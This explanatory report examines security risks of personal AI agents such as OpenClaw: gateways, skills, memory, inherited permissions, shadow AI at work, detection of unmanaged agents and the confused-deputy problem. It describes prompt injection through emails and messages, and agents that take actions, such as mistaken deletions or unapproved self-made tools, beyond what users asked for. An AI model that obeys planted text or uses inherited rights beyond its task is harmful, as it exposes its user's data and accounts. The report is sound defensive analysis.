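# Security risks of widely used personal AI agents with broad permissions

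## What a personal AI agent is and how it works

A personal AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions on one person's devices and in their accounts. A user might ask it to clear an inbox, move a dentist's appointment or rename receipts, and it then opens the mail, changes the calendar or edits the files. The best-documented example is OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own computers and talk to through chat apps such as WhatsApp.

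A chatbot also runs on a language model, but it produces text that a person has to act on before anything happens. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a classification scheme for AI agents, distinguishes agents from chatbots by four properties: an agent keeps information from one interaction to the next, plans several steps, calls outside tools to carry them out, and can act without a person approving each step. The boundary is a matter of degree, since many chatbots now search the web and keep notes on their users. Li and colleagues place OpenClaw as high as the fourth of five levels of autonomy, where an agent breaks up a complex goal and completes it. The difference matters for security because a chatbot's wrong answer does damage only if somebody relies on it, while an agent may take a wrong action before the user knows about it.

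### One request, step by step

To set up OpenClaw, a user needs a key for a model provider's service, a phone with WhatsApp and a machine that stays on, according to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*. The central part of OpenClaw is the gateway, a process that receives messages, passes them to the model and runs the tools it calls. Each computer runs one gateway, which holds the connections to the user's chat services, or channels (WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal and iMessage), according to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*. The apps and the web page for controlling the agent connect to the gateway at 127.0.0.1:18789. The address 127.0.0.1 refers to the computer itself, so by default only programs on that machine can connect directly. Phones and other computers can join as "nodes", which let the agent use a camera, a screen recorder or a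 location sensor.

Suppose a user sends the agent a WhatsApp message asking it to find the plumber's invoice in their email and save it in the tax folder. The gateway receives the message and matches it to a session, the stored conversation it belongs to. OpenClaw then assembles the text to send to the model. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, this text includes standing instructions, descriptions of the installed skills and context files from the agent's working folder. It also includes the earlier conversation and the new message.

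All of this goes to the model, which may not run on the user's machine. Users can choose a cloud model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic or run one locally, as Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw* explains. The project's launch announcement describes OpenClaw as a platform that "runs on your machine", which is true of the gateway and most of what the agent does. With a cloud model, however, the assembled text, including any private mail in it, goes to the model's provider.

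To search the mail, read a file or run a command, the model has to return a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and supplies the details. OpenClaw checks that the details have the form the tool requires and then runs the tool on the user's machine or in the user's account. It does not check whether the action is sensible, so a well-formed command to delete the tax folder passes. That judgement has to come from the model, an approval prompt or a limit the user has set beforehand.

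The tool's result, here a list of matching emails, returns to the model as more text. The model then calls another tool to open the right email and another to save the attachment, and keeps calling tools as needed until it produces an answer for the user. The gateway sends the answer to WhatsApp and saves a record of the exchange. Under the default time limit, a single attempt can run for up to 48 hours.

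The model receives the plumber's email and the user's request as words in the same sequence. This allows prompt injection, where someone places text in material the agent reads and the model follows it as if it were an instruction.

### What stays in place between requests

*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the system into the gateway, the tools, the skills, the saved sessions and the runtime that manages the cycle above. The paper emphasizes what the system saves, because an error or a hostile instruction can persist after the conversation ends.

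OpenClaw stores an agent's memory in ordinary text files on the user's disk, according to its documentation. MEMORY.md holds lasting facts and decisions, an optional USER.md holds preferences and relationships, and dated notes hold the day's working details. The agent loads the two main files at the start of a session. A background process later moves useful items from the daily notes into long-term memory and is designed to skip material from untrusted sources. Memory can contain a rule such as "ask before writing to clients", but the rule is only a reminder to the model. For rules that must be enforced, the documentation directs users to approval settings and sandboxing.

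Skills are add-ons, often written by third parties, that contain instructions and code an agent can load and use. A skill typically includes a file named SKILL.md that explains its purpose. Users can install skills from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes skills as packages with broad access to the local system. OpenClaw's developers advise users to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and to read them before enabling them.

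An agent also needs credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and tokens that prove to a service who is calling. A token is a string of characters that a service accepts in place of a password. OpenClaw users can put the key for their model provider in a configuration file. The agent connects to WhatsApp as a linked device on the user's account, using the same feature that lets a person use WhatsApp on a desktop computer. Jin and colleagues note that an agent can also act in a browser where the user has already logged in to a bank or a shop, without knowing any password.

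Finally, the agent can run without being asked. OpenClaw's *Automation* covers scheduled jobs, such as checking the inbox every 30 minutes, and runs triggered by an incoming email or a signal from an outside service. Users can also write standing orders, which OpenClaw loads into every session and which give the agent lasting authority for a defined kind of task. Setup automatically creates one recurring check. In an older version of this mechanism, called the "heartbeat", the instructions for OpenClaw suggested checking mail, calendar and social media mentions several times a day. Such an agent takes in new material from strangers, and may act on it, while its user is asleep.

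### Origin and names

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released the program as Clawdbot in November 2025. Li and colleagues describe the first version as a weekend project that ran on macOS and took instructions over WhatsApp. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, objected to the name, and Steinberger changed it to Moltbot on January 27, 2026 and to OpenClaw two days later. Reports from those weeks use all three names for the same software. *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) reported his move to OpenAI in February. Steinberger wrote at the time that the project would pass to a foundation and stay independent. He has since announced a non-profit OpenClaw Foundation with a full-time team on his author page on the project's website, *Peter Steinberger*.

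### Comparable agents

Several other products do similar work, and the main difference between them for security is where they run. Hermes, from Nous Research, is similar in design to OpenClaw. Nous Research's *Gateway Internals* describes a long-running gateway that connects Hermes to more than 20 messaging platforms, and Hermes keeps memory files that OpenClaw can import from the user's disk. Claude Code from Anthropic and Codex from OpenAI also run on the user's machine and store memory there, though they are mainly programming assistants. All of these can use files and programs already on the computer.

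The same software can also run on someone else's computer. *OpenClaw founder to OpenAI...now what?*, from the company Kilo, describes KiloClaw as OpenClaw running on Kilo's servers. This separates the agent from the files on the user's laptop, but the agent still has the same access to any mail or chat accounts the user connects to it.

ChatGPT Agent is a managed service that OpenAI operates and users give access to by connecting their accounts. Trend Micro's *Viral AI, Invisible Risks* compared it with OpenClaw in early 2026 and found the two roughly equal in most capabilities. Both choose their own route to a goal, and both need broad access to be useful. However, ChatGPT Agent typically asked for confirmation before sensitive steps such as sending an email and blocked bank transfers altogether, while OpenClaw had no compulsory approval step. OpenClaw also kept a lasting memory, while ChatGPT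 Agent mostly worked within one session. TechRadar's *What are OpenClaw Skills?* describes a similar difference in add-ons. Anthropic's own Skills for Claude run in Anthropic's infrastructure, while OpenClaw's are files on the user's machine that determine which outside tools the agent can use.

A cloud provider can impose a rule on all its users at once, but the person who installs a self-hosted agent decides which rules apply to it and may not know they have that choice.

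### Basic security terms

A permission is a right to do a particular kind of thing, such as read a folder, send email from an address or run a command. Inherited permissions are the rights an agent has because it runs as its user or holds that user's logins and tokens. Security engineers have long recommended least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the rights needed for its current task. Handling the plumber's invoice requires access to one email and one folder, but an agent running under the user's own account can usually read and change nearly everything the user can.

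A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks an agent can access. Whether an agent runs inside one often depends on its default settings. By default, OpenClaw's gateway accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but commands run on that computer without an approval prompt, which OpenClaw's *Security trust model* presents as a deliberate choice for a single trusted user.

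A system's attack surface is every point where an attacker can enter or influence it. For OpenClaw, these points include the gateway's network address, every chat channel, every web page or email the agent reads, and every installed skill. An agent's reach is everything it can read, change or send, and therefore the most that one failure can affect. Some connections add to both, which makes the two easy to confuse. For example, a mailbox lets strangers send text to the agent and also holds years of private correspondence that the agent could leak.

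### Four sources of trouble

Jin and colleagues sort attackers by where they enter: a chat channel, content the agent retrieves, a skill, or a device that connects to the gateway. For a personal agent, it is useful to group these attackers into three kinds of outsider and to add the case with no attacker.

A stranger can connect to the gateway itself if it accepts connections from outside the machine and its login is missing, stolen or faulty. An exposed instance is an installed agent whose gateway accepts connections from the public internet, whether or not it requires a login. A stranger who gets in is treated as a trusted operator and can give the agent orders directly.

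A stranger may instead write something the agent reads, such as an email, a web page, a shared document or a chat message, including one sent directly to the agent. The stranger never logs in to anything and relies on the model to follow the text. OpenClaw's developers consider direct messages the usual way things go wrong, and summarise most failures as "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked."

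An attacker who writes an add-on has an easier job, because the user installs the hostile code or instructions voluntarily. The agent can also make its own mistakes, such as misreading a request, picking the wrong folder or deleting what it should have archived. Trend Micro warns that unless the agent is required to get approval, such errors may go unnoticed until the damage is done.

All four can cause the same damage, such as an emptied mailbox, but they call for different protection. A strong password on the gateway keeps out strangers who try to connect but does nothing about a hostile email. Checking a skill before installation doesn't prevent an accidental error. Limiting what the agent can reach reduces the possible damage from all four.

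### The three conditions under study

Three features of how people deploy these agents could make such failures more likely or more harmful. These factors are structural because they come from deployment rather than from a single bug or a single model's behaviour.

Weak default settings leave security gaps that the owner never chose. Inherited permissions let the agent reach far more than its task requires. Unmanaged adoption means that people install agents for work or on work devices without the organisation's approval or knowledge, so nobody with the relevant training checks the settings or permissions. Walt Powell, a security adviser at the IT company CDW quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, contrasts this with company platforms such as Microsoft Copilot Studio, which come with corporate logins, central logs and a vetted list of connections. OpenClaw has only the controls of the machine it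 is installed on.

Sources disagree about how much these conditions explain. Infosecurity Magazine regards many of OpenClaw's problems as familiar security failures, such as excessive privilege and missing authentication, which would mean that familiar remedies should help considerably. Trend Micro, which sells monitoring tools for such agents, argues that user choices only amplify dangers inherent in any autonomous agent, and that even a perfectly configured OpenClaw would carry them. The two views are partly compatible, since an inherently manipulable agent can still do far less harm with fewer permissions. They differ on how much risk would remain after someone fixed the settings, and an unmanaged agent may have nobody responsible for doing so.

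## How personal agents spread without anyone managing them

Between November 2025 and September 2026, personal agents went from one programmer's weekend project to an app that Meta offered to the American public. Anyone can install one and connect it to a work account without asking permission, so employers often have no record of the agents acting on their data.

### How many people use personal agents

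The published figures count different things, so they do not form a single growth curve. The earliest ones measure interest. When the project was renamed in late January 2026, Steinberger wrote that it had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, a website where developers publish code, and had drawn 2 million visitors in one week (Padmanabhan, *The lobster sheds its shell for the third time*, 2026). A star works like a bookmark, and people can add one without installing anything. By March 9 the project had more than 247,000 stars, according to China Innovation Watch's *OpenClaw's China frenzy* (2026).

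According to the same article, Tencent Cloud had more than 100,000 OpenClaw users on its low-cost Lighthouse servers. This figure covers only one provider in one country, but it is closer to actual use because these people had at least set the program up.

Malay Mail's *AI 'agents' surge in popularity as security risks raise alarm* (2026), an AFP story, reported in April that OpenClaw "claims more than three million users worldwide", the figure people quote most often. The count is the project's own, and AFP does not say whether it covers daily users or anyone who has tried the agent once. Two months later, OpenClaw's press page summarised a Fast Company profile that put the number of systems running the program at half a million. One system can serve several people, and a user count may include people who have stopped using the agent, but a sixfold gap is large enough to treat the higher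 figure with caution.

In August the newsletter The AI Corner wrote that 4.7 million people had downloaded OpenClaw in a single week. The actual number of people is probably much lower, because the figure counts downloads, and each update, reinstallation or automated server setup can add another.

Meta's agent, Muse, launched on September 8 and had more than 500,000 users within a week, over 250,000 of them active daily. These numbers come from ClawBeat's *Meta's AI agent Muse draws 500,000 users in a week* (2026), an automated summary of an article in The Decoder. Users sent about two million prompts that week, or roughly four each, so many were probably still trying it out.

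The most recent data, from November, describe companies rather than individuals. The security company Nudge Security looked at its customers' systems and found that the median organisation with at least one AI agent had seven, while about 44% had more than ten, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026). The median leaves out organisations with no agents, so it does not show how common agents are. The count also includes agents that employees build inside business software, such as project trackers and sales databases. These differ from OpenClaw in design but, like OpenClaw, often act with one employee's access.

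Together, the figures leave little doubt that use grew fast. For OpenClaw, they are consistent with several hundred thousand to a few million users by mid-2026.

### How installation became easy

OpenClaw was awkward to install at first, and Steinberger told AFP in March that this was deliberate. He wanted people to stop and learn what prompt injection is, and that AI makes mistakes, before they used the program. In the same story, Wendi Whitmore, chief security intelligence officer at Palo Alto Networks, called it "pretty unrealistic" to expect users to build their own protections. She predicted that people would try the technology first and ask about securing their data later.

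Other businesses soon made OpenClaw easier to install. China Innovation Watch reports that Tencent Cloud engineers set up booths outside the company's Shenzhen headquarters to install it for anyone who brought a computer. Nearly 1,000 people came, including a retired aviation engineer and a nine-year-old. Within weeks, five large Chinese cloud providers introduced one-click installation, and sellers on the shopping site Taobao charged 100 to 500 yuan to set up the program remotely. A customer who pays a stranger to install an agent may never see the settings that control what it can do.

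OpenClaw released phone apps at the end of June, but they still connect to a gateway that the user runs on another machine. Muse doesn't require users to run a gateway, and they can reach it through its own app or WhatsApp. Steinberger had counted on the effort of setup to make people read first, but that effort had largely disappeared within a year of OpenClaw's release.

### Use at work without approval

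Krebs on Security (2026) noted in March that agents were gaining popularity, especially with developers and IT workers. Many of these workers have more access to company systems than their colleagues do, and they are used to installing their own tools.

Companies have dealt for decades with shadow IT, which is hardware, software or services that employees use without the IT department's approval. Shadow AI is the same thing with AI tools. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) distinguishes two waves of it. In the first, employees pasted text into a chatbot in a browser, and the company could monitor the traffic through its network controls. In the second, employees run agents that act on their laptops with the user's permissions.

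Most survey evidence concerns the first wave or mixes the two. Okta, which sells identity management software, found that 52% of knowledge workers used unapproved AI tools, while 90% of executives were confident in their organisation's oversight, according to Raconteur's *Unapproved AI use shows adoption is outpacing governance*. TechRadar's *Is 'Shadow AI' a threat to your business?* reports that 58% of workers surveyed by the security company BlackFog admitted using unapproved or free public AI tools, and 63% thought it acceptable to use AI without IT's approval. It also cites a Cybernews survey in which 57% of workers' direct managers supported the use of unapproved AI, so employees on those teams may not think they are breaking a rule.

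Some companies also measure which AI tools are running, rather than relying only on what people admit in surveys. Reco, which sells monitoring for AI agents, collected data from 62 large businesses between January and August 2026 and concluded that 80% of their AI tools ran without IT oversight, according to TechRadar's *Almost all AI tools are now running with no oversight from IT*. A "tool" here can be as small as a browser extension. Another vendor study, which Canale and Soulis cite, covered nearly 10,000 developers' computers. It found that about half the developers had installed at least one MCP server, a small program that gives an agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol standard.

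Nearly all these numbers come from companies that sell a remedy for the problem they measure, and none is specific to personal agents such as OpenClaw. Because the numbers agree, it is hard to doubt that unapproved AI use is common, but it is unclear how much of it involves software that can act on its own.

### How an employee's agent enters a company

An employee whose agent already manages her private calendar may want it to sort her work mail too. *Bring Your Own Agent* (The Hacker News, 2026), which argues that companies should manage such agents instead of trying to block them, lists several ways to connect it without asking the IT department.

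The simplest way for an employee to start using a personal agent at work is to connect it to a cloud account. This might be her account with Slack, Google Workspace or Microsoft 365. A consent screen shows what the agent wants to access, and she clicks "Allow". The connection uses OAuth, a standard that lets one service give another a token for a user's account without revealing the password. The click is enough if the company's administrator lets employees approve outside apps themselves.

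Such a grant lasts until somebody revokes it, which may be long after the employee has stopped using the tool. Help Net Security describes a 2025 breach in which attackers stole tokens that Salesloft's customers had granted to its AI chat tool, Drift, and used them to take data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce systems. The attackers did not have to trick any employees at those companies, because the employees had already given their consent to Drift.

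An agent can also use a saved browser login. Many agents have their own browser and password manager and can sign in to a website as the employee would. The website records an ordinary login by that employee, so unlike with a consent grant, there is no separate entry for an administrator to find and cancel.

Developers often use a third route, an access token or API key. The employee creates one in an account's settings and copies it into the agent's configuration. These credentials tend to last a long time and work for anyone who has a copy.

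The last route is the employee's own computer. A local agent such as OpenClaw can reach anything the laptop can access, including synchronised work folders and any company site where the employee is logged in. Cloud agents can now gain similar access. Meta released a Mac app for Muse on September 18 that reads files, notes, calendars and email with the user's permission, and users can also give it access to the entire disk. IT Brew's *AI agents with access to internal systems are a security concern* points out that many companies also let employees keep company information on their own phones, where a personal assistant may be able to read it.

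Employees also create agents inside software that their company has already approved. The agents Nudge Security counted ran on 15 platforms, including Zapier and Atlassian's project tools. A company may have reviewed a platform but not know that a sales manager has since built an agent on it that runs continuously with her access.

### Why inventories and network monitoring miss them

A company usually looks for unapproved software on its computers and in its network traffic. Canale and Soulis explain what a company can detect in each.

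A software inventory lists the programs installed on each computer, using records that installers leave behind. It can find a well-known product if somebody has added that product to its search list. But an agent can be a few dozen lines of code that an employee, or another agent, wrote in an afternoon. Such an agent has no installer to leave a record, and the computer shows only that Python, a general-purpose language, is running. An inventory also doesn't show whether anybody uses the programs it lists.

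Network monitoring can also miss personal agents. It can often show that a laptop has connected to OpenAI or Anthropic, but not which program made the connection, so an approved assistant and an unapproved agent look the same. Some agents reach their model through an intermediary with an unfamiliar name. Others use a model on the laptop itself, so they don't connect to a provider. Newer encryption can hide even the name of the website, and a laptop at home may not use the company's network.

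A cloud agent connected by consent avoids both methods. Data passes directly from, say, Google's servers to the agent's, as Help Net Security explains, and never crosses the company's network or touches its computers. The only place left to look is the cloud account's list of grants. Activity logs are less help because they record the employee's name whether she or her agent acted, so an investigator may be unable to tell which of them deleted a file.

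Vendors have started to adapt. Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint can now discover local AI agents on a computer by recognising their running processes. It only looks for named products, so Canale and Soulis expect it to miss home-made agents. OpenClaw is a well-known product with a process that runs all the time, so it should be easier to catch than a short script, but only on a computer the company manages.

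### A model of how unapproved tools could multiply

Canale and Soulis argue that agents will also make shadow IT grow faster, because agents create "artifacts" of their own. An agent that prepares a weekly report might write a script, schedule it to run every Monday and install an MCP server to fetch the data. Nobody approved these artifacts, and they may keep running after the employee forgets about them. Some also call a language model and can create further artifacts.

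Their model begins with shadow IT as it was before agents. The company has N employees, and A(t) of them run an agent without approval in month t. In the older situation the same number of adopters each acquire κ unapproved tools a month. Each month a share δ of the existing tools disappears, because the company finds and removes them or people abandon them. The stock of tools, S, then changes as follows:

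S(t+1) = (1 − δ) S(t) + κ A(t)

Once everyone is an adopter, the number of tools levels off at κN/δ, because the company then loses as many tools each month as its employees add.

With agents, each user creates ρ artifacts a month, and Canale and Soulis assume that ρ is much larger than κ. A fraction φ of the artifacts are themselves agentic, and these create new ones at a rate σ. The stock of artifacts, X, follows a similar equation with one extra term:

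X(t+1) = (1 − δ + σφ) X(t) + ρ A(t)

If artifacts reproduce faster than they disappear (σφ > δ), the stock of artifacts grows exponentially, even if the number of employees stays the same. If σφ is smaller than δ, the stock levels off at ρN/(δ − σφ).

In a hypothetical company of 100 people who all use agents, with values matching Canale and Soulis's illustrative ones, each employee's agent creates one artifact every two months (ρ = 0.5), existing artifacts produce new ones at 10% of the stock per month (σφ = 0.10), and 5% of the stock disappears each month (δ = 0.05). If the company already has 1,000 artifacts, then over the next month 50 disappear, employees' agents add 50, and the artifacts themselves add 100, which makes 1,100. A month later there are 1,205. Even if the employees stopped creating artifacts, the stock would still grow by 5% a month and double in a little over 14 months.

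If the company raises the monthly removal rate to 15%, it loses 150 artifacts a month and gains 150, so the stock stays at 1,000. That is still ten artifacts per employee, compared with one in the older situation under the same assumptions. This is why Canale and Soulis describe detection as necessary but insufficient. A company cannot deliberately remove artifacts it has not found, but to get back to the earlier level it would also have to slow the creation of new ones.

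They present this as an argument, not a measurement. They know of no data on σ, the rate at which artifacts create more artifacts without a person involved, and they do not claim that any company has passed the threshold. The equation also has no upper limit, while a real company would run out of useful tasks or money for computing.

The more modest part of the argument does not depend on σ. If artifacts never reproduced and 5% disappeared each month, the 100 employees in the example would still end up with 1,000 of them, because their agents create ten times as many tools as people used to acquire. This result also rests on an assumed number, but it requires only that agents make small tools easy to build, which is more plausible than tools multiplying by themselves.

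### A test of whether companies can find them

Canale and Soulis also built and tested a detector for Windows computers. Agents keep a connection open to a remote service and run commands on the computer, but so do ordinary developer tools. For any agent, one can write what Canale and Soulis call a behavioural twin, the same program connected to a service unrelated to AI. A detector that considers only the pattern of processes and connections must either flag both or miss both.

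Their program, Agent Detector, therefore also identifies the service at the other end by comparing the computer's connections with a catalogue of 184 entries for AI services. It checks whether the connected program also runs commands, and combines these results with other traces, such as configuration files and installed extensions.

The test used 12 synthetic agents, which imitated an agent's connections and commands without doing real work, and three AI components, such as an MCP server running alone. It also included nine harmless workloads, of which three were behavioural twins and most of the others were everyday developer tasks. Canale and Soulis ran everything five times on one workstation. Two simple behavioural rules flagged all three twins and an ordinary software installation, but missed two or three agents. Agent Detector flagged none of the harmless workloads and found all 12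 agents in most runs. The test was small, took place under favourable conditions and included cases that Canale and Soulis had used to correct the program, so it shows which kinds of evidence help but not how many agents the detector would find in a real company.

The result does suggest that a company that wants to find unmanaged agents has to keep a current list of AI services and look at the computers themselves. Few organisations were set up to do this when these agents arrived. IBM's 2025 study of data breaches, which Canale and Soulis cite, found that only 37% of the organisations had policies to manage AI or detect shadow AI.

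### Bans, warnings and approved alternatives

By early March, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had issued a security advisory about OpenClaw, and the worldwide count of exposed instances had passed 40,000, according to China Innovation Watch. In the same period, the country's largest cloud companies were competing to install OpenClaw for customers. The advisory left the decision to users, who were also hearing from companies that wanted to sell them servers.

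Some online services have refused to deal with agents. The Hacker News reports that Amazon blocks Muse because the agent does not identify itself as a bot while browsing. The restaurant booking service Resy has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). These rules protect the services but do little to protect the user's employer.

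The first advice to employers was to set a policy on personal agents. On February 19, 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published a *CISO Memo Template* that a company's head of security can adapt and send to staff. It explains the risks of personal desktop agents, sets out requirements for employees and lists approved alternatives. *Ready For OpenClaw To Pry Into Your Environment And Grip Your Data*, from the research firm Forrester, similarly urges companies to state whether staff may run personal agents with their work identities, and considers it inevitable that some will try.

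Approved alternatives have become easier to find since then. The Hacker News reports that OpenAI is working with Microsoft to offer its Dots agents through Agent 365, and that some of these agents will have their own identities and credentials. This would address one of the main problems with personal agents, because logs could then separate the agent's actions from the employee's.

One argument for a ban is that a company cannot check agents it does not know about, and a single unvetted agent may have access to everything its user can open. A ban is also quick. Canale and Soulis recount that Samsung banned staff from using generative AI tools in 2023 after employees uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. In Okta's survey, just over 20% of workers who used unapproved tools had shared login credentials. IBM's study found that organisations with a lot of unapproved AI use paid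 $670,000 more per breach on average, though their security may also have been weaker in other ways. A clear rule would at least inform well-meaning employees who do not know that a policy exists. Canale and Soulis think these employees account for most unapproved agents.

Critics reply that people keep using banned AI tools and hide it. David Shepherd, an executive at the software company Ivanti, argues in *When AI assistants go rogue* that bans tend to make people conceal their use even more. Ivanti's research found that nearly a third of people who use generative AI at work hide it from their employer, some to keep a competitive edge and others because they fear for their jobs. In BlackFog's survey, 60% agreed that unapproved AI was worth the security risk if it helped them meet a deadline. Canale and Soulis cite a mathematical model of company AI policies in which prohibition left almost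 as much risk as taking no special measures. They designed Agent Detector to show employees a notice about company policy and never block anything, because they argue that blocking moves people to personal devices, where the company sees even less.

This evidence shows that some employees ignore bans, but not that bans are ineffective, because the surveys do not compare companies that prohibited agents with companies that allowed them. A policy that half the staff obey may still halve the number of agents. The surveys are also mainly about chatbots, which anyone can open on a phone. A personal agent is only useful at work if it can connect to work accounts, which gives the employer some control that it lacks over chatbots. If the company stops employees from approving outside apps, they can no longer connect an agent by clicking "Allow". They could still connect one through saved passwords,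 access tokens or local programs, but these take more effort.

TechRadar's *Many firms don't know what their workers are sharing with AI tools* cites data from SailPoint, another identity management company, indicating that workers keep using ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude even when their employer provides a different tool. In BlackFog's survey, many workers complained that the AI their company gave them did not suit their needs. An approved agent that cannot read an employee's mail is safer than OpenClaw, but an employee who wants help with her mail still has a reason to install OpenClaw.

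## How an agent comes to hold its user's permissions

An employee who installs OpenClaw to sort her mail usually doesn't write down what it may and may not do. Most of its permissions come from the account it runs under, the services she connects, the browser it uses and the keys she copies into its files. Several of these can give access to the same data. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) gives the example of ChatGPT, which can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, a browser tool with the user's Google login, or a tool that runs code and has an access token. Disconnecting the Drive tool leaves the other two routes open.

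### Four ways to inherit a right

An agent usually gets the broadest permissions by running under the user's account on the computer. An operating system decides what a program may do mainly by checking whose account it runs under. If the user starts OpenClaw herself, it can generally open, change and delete her documents, launch other programs and control her browser. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) points out that an instruction in ordinary language can therefore become a command to the operating system. These permissions don't expire while the program runs, and they return whenever it restarts. The computer's records name the user's account, so a file the agent deleted looks like one she deleted, unless separate software logs which program did it.

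A delegated access token, the kind a user grants by clicking "Allow", can be narrower. It lists the permitted actions, so a user can let an agent read her calendar without letting it change anything. But the choices are often coarse, and permission to read mail usually covers the whole mailbox. The token may expire within an hour or so, but the agent commonly also receives a second token that it can exchange for new ones, so the grant lasts until somebody revokes it. Because the service issued the token to a particular app, it can tell the agent's requests from the user's. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) lists this traceability as an advantage of delegated tokens. Even so, an employer's activity logs may show only the employee's name.

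An agent that controls a person's browser can use her saved sessions on websites. When she logs in to a site, it gives her browser a cookie, a piece of data that the browser sends with each later request so that she doesn't have to log in again. The agent's requests carry the same cookie, and the session has no list of permitted actions to limit them, so the agent can do nearly anything she could do on the site, such as change a delivery address. The website decides how long the session lasts. Banks often end one after a few idle minutes, while shops and mail services may keep it open for weeks. The site usually cannot tell whether the user or the agent is acting, although unnaturally fast clicking may reveal the agent. Some sites ask for the password again before a sensitive step, but this doesn't stop an agent that can also use the password manager.

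Finally, users store keys in configuration files or in environment variables, which are values the operating system passes to a program when it starts. The agent can do whatever the key allows, and many keys give access to an entire account. A key typically works until its owner replaces or revokes it. The service can distinguish the agent from the user's other programs only if the user created a separate key for it. Goel adds that any command the agent runs can read the keys in its environment, even those it doesn't need.

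Companies that deliberately deploy agents also have trouble managing the agents' identities. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, 31% of organisations let agents operate under human users' identities and 43% used accounts shared by several programs, while 52% gave at least some agents identities meant for software. More than two-thirds could not clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's.

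### Least privilege

The classic source for least privilege, the rule that a program should hold only the rights its current task needs, is Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Saltzer and Schroeder also define a "principal" as the entity to which a computer system grants rights, and call it the unit of accountability. When an agent runs under an employee's account, the principal is the employee, not the agent. The system therefore has no separate entry in which to give the agent fewer rights than she has, and no separate name under which to record what the agent did.

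*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) explains why common operating systems work this way. Windows and Unix attach to each file a list of who may use it. Programs start and stop constantly, so a list of running programs would be out of date almost immediately. The lists therefore name user accounts, which change slowly, and the system treats everything running under one account alike. An owner can create a separate account for an agent and give it less access than her own, but that account would still have the same rights whether the agent was renaming a photo or filing a tax return.

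### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how a program can misuse rights that it holds for a good reason. Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers, had a compiler, which is a program that translates code into machine instructions. Engineers gave the compiler the right to write files in the protected directory where it was stored, so that it could collect statistics on how people used the programming language. Users could also have the compiler save debugging notes in a file of their choice. One user gave it the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it write the notes over the billing records.

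Hardy finds no easy answer to who was to blame. The code that wrote the debugging notes was correct at first and became unsafe only when the engineers gave the compiler another permission for a different purpose. Making the compiler refuse that one file name would have left other sensitive files exposed. Hardy concludes that the compiler acted with authority from two sources, the user and the company, and had no way to specify which authority applied to which file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

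A personal agent is in a similar position between its user and everyone who writes to her. Suppose a stranger emails to ask for the latest price list, and the agent finds the file and attaches it to a reply. The stranger had no access to the file, but the agent did because it was acting as the user. The compiler received the file name separately from its other input, so engineers could have tied the name to the user's authority. An agent's developers don't have that separation, because the model reads the user's request and the email as one sequence of text. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a post from a company that sells security tools, predicts that agents will make confused deputies more common.

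### Ambient authority and choices made at run time

Hardy's compiler never had to choose which of its rights to use. Miller and colleagues call this ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world of doors without keys, where each door opens by itself for anyone entitled to enter. When a program on a Unix computer asks to open a file, it presents no credential for that file, and the system decides by checking the account the program runs under. An agent running under the user's account therefore takes every action with all her rights on that computer, even if she only asked it to summarise a web page.

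Hardy and Miller's group favour an alternative called a capability, a reference that both identifies one resource and gives permission to use it. In Hardy's version, the user would have passed the compiler a capability for her own output file, and the compiler would have used it to write the notes. She could not have passed a capability for the billing file, because she didn't have one.

A developer can often work out in advance which rights an ordinary program needs. A backup program, for example, reads certain folders and writes to a certain disk. A personal agent's needs are harder to predict because the model chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one. If the user fixes the agent's rights once, they have to cover every task she might ever request. Under least privilege, the agent would have only the rights needed for its current task. The more varied her requests are,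 the more unneeded rights the agent holds during each task.

It is also hard to tell how much a permission allows. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of an assistant that its developers had restricted to a list of approved commands. The developers chose commands that agents often used in benchmark tests and left out obviously dangerous ones. But two of the approved commands, one for finding files and one for editing text, had little-known features that can start other programs, so approving them in effect allowed the assistant to run almost anything.

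### An example: moving a meeting

Suppose a user has given an agent full permissions for her mail and calendar, and it can also use her files and a shell, the program it uses to run commands. She asks it to move her 3 pm meeting to 4 pm. The table compares the permissions the agent needs for this task with those it has.

| Connection | Needed for this request | Held by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Read today's events and change the time of one | Read, change and delete all her events, past and future |
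| Mail | Nothing, if the calendar notifies the guests | Read and delete every message, and send new ones in her name |
| Files | Nothing | Read, change and delete nearly everything she can |
| Shell | Nothing | Run nearly any program she can, including one that reads stored keys or sends data elsewhere |

The agent needs its calendar rights for a few seconds but keeps all its rights after the meeting has moved.

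The request could be more complicated. If the user has two meetings at 3 pm, the agent may have to search her mail to find out which one she means. If a guest cannot receive calendar updates, the agent may have to write to him. Each complication adds a right to the middle column, but the user cannot know which ones apply until the agent has opened the calendar. Even then, the agent would need access to only one email thread and permission to send one message, rather than access to years of correspondence.

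The rows also overlap, so an agent may be able to do more than its list of connected tools suggests. If the user removes the file tool but leaves the shell, the agent can still read her files by running a command. Disconnecting the mail tool without revoking its token may not help much either if the token is in a file the shell can read.

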